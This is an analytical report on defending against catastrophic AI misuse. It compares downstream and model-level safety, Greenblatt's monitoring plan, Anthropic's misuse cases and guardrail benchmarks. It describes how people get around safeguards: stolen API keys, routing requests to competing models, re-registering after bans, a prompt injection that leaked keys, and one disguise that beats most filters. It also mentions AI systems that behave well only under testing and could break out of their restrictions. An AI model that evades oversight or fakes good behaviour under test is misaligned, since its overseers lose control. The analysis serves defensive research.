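People who draw the more hopeful conclusion often use the word "downstream". *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on a frontier model itself, such as assessing whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Downstream work assesses a system in the setting where people use it, as engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and weather. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor use "downstream" for places still further from the model, where an attacker uses its output.

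*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, explains the idea with the example of an email that tells someone about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The email is phishing, meaning it tricks its reader into giving an attacker access, only if the attachment is malicious. The model that writes the email never sees the attachment, so it can't tell whether the request came from an attacker or an office manager. It could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails.

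Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They argue that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the weapon. Most of the questions that arise in these steps are about general biology, so a model guaranteed never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

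Neither example involves a jailbreak. The attacker asks for something that looks harmless, and the model behaves as its developers intended. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly criticize attempts to make the model itself safe, but a prompt filter has the same problem. Suppose a marketing firm puts a guardrail on its writing assistant. A request for a persuasive email about an urgent deadline looks just like the firm's normal work, so better jailbreak detection won't help.

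One could give the model or filter more information about the user. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the same two authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that this would require extensive access to personal data. It would break the security principle of least privilege, by which a program gets only the access its task requires, and would give attackers more data to steal. The two authors allow some exceptions to their argument. For example, a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The two authors also accept that training a model to refuse can slow down casual attackers.

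For other misuse, they prefer defenses at the point of attack. Email scanners and browser warnings stop phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For cyberattacks, they want defenders to find and fix flaws in software. For biological weapons, they recommend checks when someone tries to buy what is needed to make one. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the institute, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and paying researchers who report software flaws in places such as hospitals and power grids. Such defenses also work against attackers who don't use AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to help against misaligned AI.

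Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he calls guardrails "modestly effective" on models that a provider hosts. His main worry is open-weight models. A user who downloads one can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, with little loss of ability, and others have already published versions modified this way. A well-funded attacker who switches to an open-weight model has to supply the computers and accept results slightly behind those of frontier models. Because this attacker's requests never reach the filter, even one that understood the context of every request wouldn't stop the attack.

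Rescorla also explains why the best place to intervene depends on the weapon. Two physicists once designed plausible nuclear weapons using only published literature, but the nuclear material needed to build one is hard to get. Many ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are easier to get, but the laboratory work is difficult and sometimes dangerous, so advice from an AI could matter more for these weapons. Since nobody can make every model withhold such advice, he wants governments to restrict the ingredients and look for attempts to acquire them. For software, he prioritizes critical systems, such as hospitals and water supplies, and widely used free programs without a large company supporting them.

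Rescorla's advice on agents is the most relevant to the vendors. He recommends treating the model as if it were as malicious as possible and limiting what it can do. The refund limit in the kitchenware shop's payment software is one such limit.

On this view, some products deserve much more credit than others. Permission controls for agents rate highly. So do logs, because Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives. A prompt filter might deter some careless attackers. Attack testing would need a different purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor want it to give defenders early warning of what attackers can do with the latest models, while vendors mostly test what strangers can get a company's chatbot to say.

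On this view, much of the most valuable work happens outside the AI security market. A company that updates hospital software or screens DNA orders may do more to prevent a catastrophe than one that sells an AI firewall. Schulhoff is far more dismissive of the vendors than this conclusion seems to require. Still, he and Rescorla would spend a company's security budget in much the same way, starting with permissions and leaving prompt filters until last.

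Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that downstream defenses are costly for the rest of society, while AI developers keep the profits from their models. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost but see no legal way to make them. A hospital that has to update its software faster because of AI pays for a danger it didn't create. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the US government has done little to strengthen these defenses, partly because so many agencies and organizations would have to work together.

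### When downstream defense comes too late

Cullen O'Keefe replied directly to the 2024 essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This objection is modest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for exceptions. Whether it matters depends on how many serious threats are exceptions.

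Biological weapons may be one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, calls engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. An AI without any aims of its own could add to this risk by making pathogens easier to design and produce, and the post says frontier models already help in a meaningful way. Defending against a pathogen is also harder than defending against phishing. An email company can update its spam filter overnight after an attack, but vaccinating a billion people takes much longer. Screening DNA orders helps before an attack if every supplier does it, but it does little against a government with its own laboratories. Even so, the post accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies for strengthening defenses may be right.

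Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in software. Rescorla cites a report from Mozilla that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla had early access to the model and could fix them. Other organizations will often be slower, and attackers with similar tools are likely to find the same flaws before a fix reaches every computer. Someone at Mozilla has argued that a program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders should eventually remove them all. Rescorla thinks this may happen, but expects attackers to outpace defenders in the short term.

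Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, as the first internet worms did. They accept that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run, although they think open-weight models will catch up within months. A provider that holds back a model gives hospitals a few months to prepare. A deployer's guardrail can't give them that time, because many other people can already rent the model by the time the deployer can.

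Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. This process does catch faulty products, but a misaligned system that behaves well because it is being tested would pass.

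*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a simulation of evolving creatures. A researcher wanted to remove any creature whose mutation made it reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment. The creatures evolved to recognize the test and stopped reproducing during it, then reproduced quickly afterward. They weren't intelligent and had no plan to deceive anyone. Korzekwa worries that an advanced AI whose goals conflict with ours would have a reason to do the same deliberately.

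Korzekwa was criticizing proposals to regulate AI like other products, by testing each finished system before release. He adds that a dangerous system might escape or cause harm while its developers are still training it. A guardrail that customers install after release would not help then.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception, and defenses outside the model add protection. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

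Scott Alexander disagrees in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He accepts that monitoring and other controls can work while AI is close to human ability, but not that they would work against a hostile superintelligence. Ordinary cybersecurity assumes, for example, that the spam filter isn't working against its owner and that no attacker will spend a government's resources on one victim. Intelligence agencies can't make these assumptions. They have excellent computer security and still have to worry that an employee is working for the enemy. Alexander thinks people will similarly have to make sure that a superintelligence doesn't want to harm them.

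Rescorla's advice to assume that the model is malicious seems to answer this only if the limits around the model hold. Those limits are also software. Rescorla cites Anthropic's report that Mythos found previously unknown flaws in every major web browser, and a model that good at finding flaws might find one in the program that restricts it. A $50 refund limit is a good defense against a confused or hijacked shopping assistant, but a much weaker one against a system that can break into the payment software. Alexander still thinks controls are worth having early on, because they give people time to find something better. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive.

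## Whether catastrophic misuse would pass through an enterprise filter

A guardrail can stop only the requests that reach it. Someone who wants an AI's help to cause mass harm has four main ways to get it: an account with a model provider, an open-weight model, another company's application, or a company's agent they have hijacked. These routes differ in who can notice the requests, identify the user and intervene.

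| Route | Who sees the requests | Who knows the user | Who can ban or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | The provider | The provider, from account and payment details | The provider |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computers | Nobody else | Nobody | Nobody |
| Open-weight model rented from a host | The host, if it looks | The host, from account and payment details | The host |
| Another company's application | The company and the provider | The company, if users log in | The company can ban the user, and the provider can ban the company |
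| Hijacked agent | The company and the provider | Often nobody | The company can shut off the agent and report the attack |

A deployer's guardrail is absent when someone uses a direct account or runs an open-weight model at home.

When a request goes through another company's application, neither that company nor the model provider knows both who is asking and whether the question is worrying. Suppose a customer asks the kitchenware shop's assistant about growing viruses. The shop has the customer's name and address from an order, but nobody there knows which questions about viruses are worrying. The provider employs people who do, but it may see only the shop's account, so it can warn the shop or cut off its access but can't ban the customer.

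### Catching the person or blocking the message

In a 2023 exchange with another AI safety researcher, Aidan O'Gara argued that work on adversarial robustness should count as safety research, because a terrorist could jailbreak a model and use it to make a biological weapon. He cited automated attacks by Zou and colleagues, which succeeded in 46.9% of attempts on GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude 2. He thought filters had the same weakness, and pointed to a game from the guardrail vendor Lakera in which players attack a model behind increasingly complex defenses. The defenses make the game harder, but a determined player can still win.

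Ryan Greenblatt replied that a provider might manage the danger without robust models. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* gives his plan. The provider would remove biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to people who prove their identity, for example with a passport. Several different models would monitor the queries and answers, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. The provider would permanently ban anyone who sought help with a weapon or tried a jailbreak, and would refer would-be terrorists to the FBI.

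The plan depends on a weapon taking many queries to build. Greenblatt guessed that it would take hundreds or thousands, because he expected the danger to come from many hours of expert advice. To be conservative, suppose it takes 100 and the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. If they also flag 0.1% of harmless queries, the experts have to read about 1,000 harmless queries in every million.

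Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous messages but never connects them to a person. Someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one message through. This filter is 19 times as likely as Greenblatt's monitors to recognize a given dangerous message, but the person it blocks can keep trying. Getting 100 answers would take about 2,000 attempts, but software can send most of them.

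Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which probably isn't quite true, because a disguise that works once will often work again. In the extreme case, if everyone sends the same number of queries, monitors that catch 5% of queries might catch every query from one user in 20 and none from the other 19. The chance of catching a particular user would then be 5% instead of 99.4%. Greenblatt's answer is to use a variety of monitors and ban people before they can learn what works. For the filter that only blocks, 64% is too high if the 20 messages are nearly identical, and too low if the attacker learns from each refusal.

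The result also depends on how many queries a misuser needs. Greenblatt says a few very good answers, perhaps between 1 and 30, might be enough. The monitors would have about a 79% chance of catching someone who needed 30 answers, but only about a 40% chance of catching someone who needed 10. He doubts that so few answers would help much, but says this might be where he and others disagree. Even if the monitors catch 99.4% of misusers, about one in 170 gets through, so he suggests that a provider with more than three open FBI investigations should either close the service or make it much more reliable.

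O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still relied on automated monitors, so more robust monitors would make it cheaper. Having people read every message would be expensive. If a subscriber paying $20 a month sends 300 messages and each takes 15 seconds to read, the reading costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour. He thought models of the time could probably meet the 5% standard, but worried that later attacks would beat monitors more than 95% of the time. Their views ended up fairly close, since Greenblatt agreed that robustness would help considerably and O'Gara had never wanted robustness work to take up more than 5% or 10% of safety research.

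At the time, nobody had publicly built or tested such a system, but providers have since adopted parts of it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic requires users of its Fable 5 model to accept 30 days of data retention and passes a very broad range of biology questions to a weaker model.

### What a shop can do with an alarm

Both researchers were writing about model providers. A guardrail that blocks messages without recording who sent them resembles the 95% filter, however high its detection rate. If its customers log in, a deployer such as the shop could also count how many messages the guardrail blocks for each of them and close the accounts of people who keep trying.

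But someone would have to read the alarms. With 100,000 messages a month and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the shop would get about 100 false alarms a month about weapons and very likely never a real one. A shop employee can't easily tell a dangerous question about bacteria from an odd one about food poisoning, and would probably stop reading the alarms after a year of false ones. If the guardrail records only its verdicts, as Cloudflare's does, the employee would have no text to read.

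A ban by the shop would also achieve less than a ban by the model provider. A customer banned by the shop can still use any other application, including one built on the same model, while a provider's ban removes direct access to all its models.

A vendor whose filter runs in front of thousands of applications is better placed than the shop. It could look for the same person trying several of them, and could employ a few specialists to read the alarms from all of them. Its customers would have to let it compare their users, and it would have to recognize people who change their names and network addresses. It would then be much more like the provider in Greenblatt's plan. But the kitchenware shop has as little reason to pay for this monitoring as for a stricter weapons filter.

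### The routes people have taken

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four-fifths of these users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The most common activity was building tools such as malware. Only 54 users used the model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but they had some of the highest risk scores.

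This suggests that direct access is common, but it is weak evidence of how often people use other companies' applications, because the sample contains only accounts that Anthropic could identify and ban. If someone had asked a shop's AI assistant for malware, the request would have looked like part of the shop's traffic.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes routes in more detail and includes five cases of worrying biological research, none of which involved someone extracting advice from an ordinary company's assistant. In one, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research meant to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its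 models. The platform routed their requests through the United States and used a service that kept no record of the contents. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

So the route in this case was another company's application, but that company was helping its users get around the safeguards. Such a company won't buy a guardrail to stop its own customers. It also isn't unusual for attackers to switch between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they may use different ones at different stages of their work.

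Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform returned within days under new identities. This is a problem for Greenblatt's calculation, which assumes that catching someone once is enough to stop them. At a 5% detection rate, the monitors would catch an average of five of the 100 queries, so a person who could replace a banned account five times would have a better than even chance of finishing. That's why Greenblatt wanted passport checks, but those would have to catch stolen or invented identities.

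In another case, a researcher planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on the weakest ones, which Anthropic estimates gave limited help. This is decent evidence that a provider's filter can reduce the quality of the help a person gets, even when it doesn't stop them. But in two cases about venoms and toxins, the filter allowed most of the work because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concluded that it can't reliably judge such users' intentions with filters alone, and that it also needs retained data and information about who the users are and where they work.

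These cases should be interpreted with some caution. Anthropic doesn't claim that the working scientists involved meant harm. It chose the cases because they were notable, and they support its policy of giving vetted users extra access.

The cyber cases show that attackers can also get around a guardrail by stealing an API key, the secret code that a company's software uses to access a model and that the provider uses to bill the company. A thief with a key can send requests straight to the provider, bypassing the guardrail that the key's owner installed around its application. The provider receives the requests, but they appear to come from the owner. Anthropic describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, who stole keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A political activist ran a month-long campaign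 entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

The best evidence for the security vendors is how one Russian-speaking group stole keys to several providers' AI models. The group planted malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated testing, which made the system reveal the keys. It then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. It hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did. A product that detected the planted instructions, or kept the keys out of the system's reach, could have prevented the first theft. If such a group got access to a very capable unreleased model, the damage could extend far beyond the company that lost its keys.

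### How much help a novice gets

Filters can prevent a catastrophe only if the model's help would have made a difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a laboratory whether models help novices do biology. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Half of the participants could use only the internet, while the others also had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

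Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

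Since the filters were off, the trial also indicates how much a perfect filter could have prevented, which was not much for these participants and models. But so few participants succeeded that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The participants also had a stocked laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people get equipment and materials.

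AI seems to help novices more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The experiment had 57 novices, who used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Participants in the laboratory trial had much the same models, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from better AI.

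The laboratory trial also bears on Greenblatt's assumption about queries. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 each over the trial, and most people still failed. If even a tenth of those prompts had looked dangerous, a monitor with a 5% chance of detecting each one would have caught the person about 99% of the time. But questions about keeping cells alive look much the same whoever asks them, so the share that looked dangerous could be far lower.

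Models have improved since mid-2025. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1, one of its 2026 models, has reached a level it calls CB-1, at which a person with only basic technical training would get real help from the model in making a known chemical or biological weapon. It doesn't think the model reaches CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, though it says this with some uncertainty. It was already less sure about the earlier Mythos 5 than about previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These are a company's judgments about its own models, and nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with them, but they are a good reason not to treat the trial as conclusive.

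They also affect how much a deployer's guardrail adds. Anthropic lets only vetted people and organizations use Mythos 5.1 directly, and puts biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, which it offers more widely. If the kitchenware shop uses Fable, a weapons question has to get past Anthropic's filter as well as the shop's. The shop's guardrail then only backs up the filter of a company with more expertise and a stronger reason to care.

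### Companies that host open-weight models

The backup argument doesn't apply to open-weight models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares 13 of them. On the text questions in a test of practical virology, experts scored 21.1%, Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%, and the best of the 13 scored 56.4%. In a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 beat the score Reflection used to represent experts. As the laboratory trial showed, a good score on such questions doesn't mean a model can guide a novice through the work.

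These models vary widely in how often they refuse. Reflection gave them 398 high-risk biology requests that they were supposed to decline. One model declined 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. None of the other ten declined more than 35.9%. The requests contained no elaborate jailbreaks, so a determined person would probably be refused less often.

Reflection also gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, which was about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That seems too strong for such a small trial with no group working without AI. The one high score also matters because one person's success could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

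Anyone can download these models, but running a large one is harder. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, which take up roughly 250 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each, and an ordinary computer doesn't have that much memory. Many people will therefore rent access from a company that hosts the model, and a filter the host buys may be the only check besides the model's own training.

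A filter can do much more good here than at the kitchenware shop. Suppose a model refuses 35% of dangerous requests and the host's filter catches 80% of the rest. The filter then cuts the share that gets an answer from 65% to 13%, a drop of 52 percentage points. In the earlier example, the provider's safeguards missed 10% of requests and the deployer's guardrail missed 20% of those, so the guardrail cut the share from 10% to 2%, a drop of only 8 points. Both examples use invented numbers and assume that the two layers' mistakes are unrelated, but a filter will usually matter more when the other safeguards are weaker.

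A company that hosts open-weight models is also well placed to carry out a plan like Greenblatt's. He says his proposals don't help at all with open-weight models, which is true when people run the models themselves. But a host takes payments, can see requests, and can ban or report customers, so it could monitor its users much as a provider does. Software from one of the vendors could do the monitoring, provided it tracked users and somebody qualified read the alarms.

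Attackers could avoid a host's filter by choosing a host without one, or by renting computers and installing the model themselves. The company renting out the computers would not see their requests. Installing the model themselves takes more money and skill, so a host's filter would mainly stop people who have little of either, and a state weapons program could easily avoid it.

Hosts may decide that a filter isn't worth the trouble if their competitors don't have one. Reflection reasoned similarly when it released Beam, judging that the model added no material risk compared with open-weight models that were already available. That may well be right. But if every developer and host reasons this way, no company has an incentive to be more careful than the least careful one.

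### Who is legally responsible

A law could give deployers a reason to buy a weapons filter, but the main European rules put the responsibility on providers. The European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Providers who sign commit to assessing and reducing the risk of CBRN weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, and to reporting serious incidents. The kitchenware shop has no such duties, so the code, like the California act, gives it no direct reason to buy a weapons filter. A deployer can become a provider if it retrains a model heavily enough, but few shops would do that.

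For closed models this is a sensible arrangement, because the provider sees the requests, has the experts and can ban people.

With open-weight models, the duty to act and the ability to act fall to different companies. A developer such as Reflection can test its model and train it to refuse before release, but it can't see what people ask afterwards or ban anyone. A host can monitor requests and ban users, but running somebody else's model generally doesn't make it the provider under the Act. Mawby and Landes's argument that governments can mandate safety products therefore applies better to hosts than to shops. A rule requiring hosts to monitor for weapons requests would create customers for the vendors where a bought filter could prevent the most harm.

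## How well the filters detect dangerous requests

A company that hosts an open-weight model can choose from dozens of filters to block weapons questions, but some published comparisons come from companies that sell filters. Researchers at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a research center in Paris, have worked on two independent comparisons, published in July 2025 and June 2026. The second was larger and overturned part of the earlier result.

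### Five products against a one-line question

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested Lakera's guardrail, NVIDIA's NeMo, Protect AI's LLM Guard, Meta's Prompt Guard and WhyLabs' LangKit. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, with the harmful ones split evenly across 11 categories. They also disguised prompts to make more than 5,000 jailbreaks. For comparison, they gave six general models, such as GPT-4, a short instruction to output 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

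GPT-4, the other five general models and NeMo caught all 30 of the plain CBRN requests. Lakera caught 19 (63.3%) and LangKit caught 6 (20%). LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none.

NeMo's perfect score is weak evidence for specialized filters, because in this test NeMo passed each prompt to GPT-3.5, an older general model, with more detailed instructions. NeMo also flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4.

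Mariaccia and colleagues describe LLM Guard and Prompt Guard as jailbreak detectors and acknowledge testing both outside their advertised purpose, so the zeros count less against them. A jailbreak detector looks for signs that someone is trying to trick a model. Asking directly how to build a bomb involves no trick, so a deployer with such a detector relies on the model itself to refuse.

LLM Guard seems to have caught 79.9% of actual jailbreaks, more than DeepSeek V3 (60.5%) or Mistral Large (64.4%). This is uncertain because two headings in the main results table appear to be swapped.

 

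Lakera's average detection rate over the 11 categories of plain requests is 66.5%, but the table lists that figure as its rate on disguised requests. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking, because the overall score weights the two rates equally. Half of that score is for avoiding false alarms, so a filter that never flagged anything would get 0.5 out of 1.

A jailbreak detector could still disappoint a buyer, because models don't reliably refuse harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models whether prompts were harmful and separately had them respond to the same prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior contradicted its judgment on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. Some of these contradictions were refusals of questions the model had called harmless, but often the model answered a question it had called harmful.

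Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that none of the five products was good enough for high-stakes use, and that a filter's general ability to understand language mattered more than specialized training.

### The larger test in 2026

The second conclusion held for about a year, until *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. It ran each specialized filter only on its main task, which removed the unfairness to jailbreak detectors. Its test of plain requests has 300 harmless prompts in total, plus 100 harmful ones in each of 11 categories. A separate test covers models' answers.

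The best specialized filters and the best general models each caught between 93% and 96% of the harmful material, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. The specialized filters were typically about five times as fast. Qwen3Guard, a freely available filter that scored highest on requests, took 0.19 seconds per prompt. An earlier abstract by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia also said the best filters were about ten times cheaper. The revised paper drops this claim because the cost depends more on how a company runs the filter. Using a different graphics card and processing many prompts together typically cut the cost per prompt by a factor of 26.

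Detection rates for CBRN and cyberattack requests, the two categories closest to catastrophic misuse, varied far more than the averages at the top. The table shows the share of plain requests in each category that some of the systems caught, and the share of harmless prompts they flagged.

| System | CBRN requests caught | Cyber requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 100% | 99% | 0.0% |
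| IBM Granite Guardian | 99% | 98% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 98% | 92% | 20.3% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron Safety Guard | 98% | 94% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 88% | 90% | 2.3% |
| Meta Llama Guard 4 | 77.4% | 86% | 2.0% |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | 51% | 7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2, asked if the prompt is harmful | 99% | 99.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, asked the same | 75.2% | 81.8% | 0.0% |

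Lakera's CBRN result rose from 63.3% in the earlier test to 98%. Easier prompts could explain some of this, but Llama Guard 4's result only rose from 70% to 77.4% between the same two tests, so Lakera has probably changed its product. It also flagged 20.3% of harmless prompts, up from 10.1%, although the two tests used different harmless prompts. At the kitchenware shop, that rate would mean about 20,000 false alarms among 100,000 messages a month. Waibl and colleagues used Lakera's default settings. A shop would surely choose looser ones, which would probably also catch fewer weapons questions.

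Qwen3Guard's average detection rate of 94.9% depends on a setting that treats prompts it labels "controversial" as harmful. If a deployer let those prompts through, the rate would fall to 82.3%.

Microsoft's filter caught 93% of sexual prompts and 90% of both hate speech and self-harm prompts, so its weak results on weapons and hacking suggest that Microsoft designed it for other problems. These figures come from a single run, but a second test also found it weak on cybersecurity. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples generated from over 150 published safety policies. Microsoft's caught 1.8% of the harmful cybersecurity examples, while Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 79.7%. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, the model family behind Cloudflare's content filter, caught 69.8%, and the smaller version caught 53.3%.

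A company that buys a guardrail, or a government that requires one, could therefore get a product that catches almost all plainly worded weapons questions or very few of them.

The high scores cover only prompts with obvious harmful intent, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline ones. One of the CBRN examples asks how to make a deadly biological weapon. A filter that catches 98% of such requests might catch hardly any of the ordinary-looking laboratory questions that a person planning an attack would also ask.

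### Disguised requests and hidden instructions

General models had a higher median detection rate than specialized detectors on three of the four jailbreak datasets. On the fourth, a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in practice, the median was about 92% for specialized detectors and 73% for general models. The specialized detectors may have done better there because their developers had trained them on similar public examples.

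The specialized detectors also raised far more false alarms. Waibl and colleagues put harmless questions into the same disguises to test whether a system reacted to the question or the disguise. Lakera caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless questions, while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the application. The kitchenware shop loses little by blocking every prompt written in the style of a jailbreak, because hardly any of its customers write that way. A company whose customers write fiction or test software would lose more. Lakera's false alarms on ordinary prompts are harder to justify.

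Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.2, but its detection rate was also lower, at 86.4%. A host can't assume that switching its filter to a more capable model will catch more attacks.

Two specialized detectors did best on prompt injection. Lakera caught 95.6% of injections and flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, while PIGuard, an openly available detector, caught 92.1% and flagged only 0.3%. No general model caught more than 69.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models, because Waibl and colleagues asked them whether the text was harmful, and some prompt injections, such as a hidden instruction to write a poem, aren't. On the dataset with more obviously malicious instructions, GPT-5.2 caught 96%, close to PIGuard's 99%.

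This is good evidence that some specialized products do something useful that a general model doesn't do by default. The test included no agents using tools, so it doesn't show how well these products protect agents. Waibl and colleagues also left loss of control out of their harm categories because they considered it not applicable to filters of this kind.

### Who writes the test

Guardrails AI, a vendor, publishes an index that compares 24 systems. Waibl and colleagues point out that the company's own products lead most categories. Those products may be the best, but a vendor that runs a test can choose the categories, the prompts and the settings for competitors' products, and can train its filter on examples that resemble the test.

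Bias can also get in by accident, and it can be large enough to put the wrong system first. When Waibl and colleagues first ran their test, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of everything else. They had used a modified Mistral model to write some of the harmful prompts, and suspected that its style made those prompts easier for the small model to detect. After they had a different model paraphrase the prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely moved.

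The *POLY-GUARD* researchers aren't entirely independent either. Two list an affiliation with Virtue AI, an AI security company, though none of the 19 guardrails they tested is a Virtue AI product. Waibl and colleagues declare no competing interests and had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. Mariaccia's involvement also counts in their favor, because their results contradict the main conclusion of the 2025 study, which Mariaccia led.

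### Why a fixed list flatters a filter

BELLS-O supports Schulhoff's objection that fixed lists of attacks don't reflect real attackers, who keep trying until something works. GPT-5.2 caught 84.4% of the jailbreaks that Waibl and colleagues made themselves, but only 11.6% of those with one disguise. Of the 19 systems they tested, 17 caught fewer than half of the requests with that disguise. An attacker who discovers this by trial and error will use the same disguise every time, so a deployer can infer very little from the 84.4% average about how often GPT-5.2 would catch that attacker.

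Some of these misses would be harmless. Waibl and colleagues tested the filters without a model behind them, so they didn't check whether a model could understand each disguised request and give a useful answer.

Attackers can also invent new disguises after the tester has finished the list. Kang and colleagues found that most guardrails remained vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. The guardrails held up better on the most severe content, which is a mildly encouraging result for catastrophic risk.

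When a vendor adds a new attack to its filter's training data, the filter's score on that attack will rise, but the higher score mainly shows that the filter stops attacks the vendor already knows about. To measure how well it stops new attacks, someone has to pay skilled people to try to break it and record how long they take.

### What Anthropic's filters did differently

Anthropic has tested filters for its own models in this way. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list, which they call a constitution, of what the filter should allow and forbid. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model write examples of both kinds from the list, used software to paraphrase, translate and disguise the examples, and trained two classifiers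 on the results. One checks the user's input. The other reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

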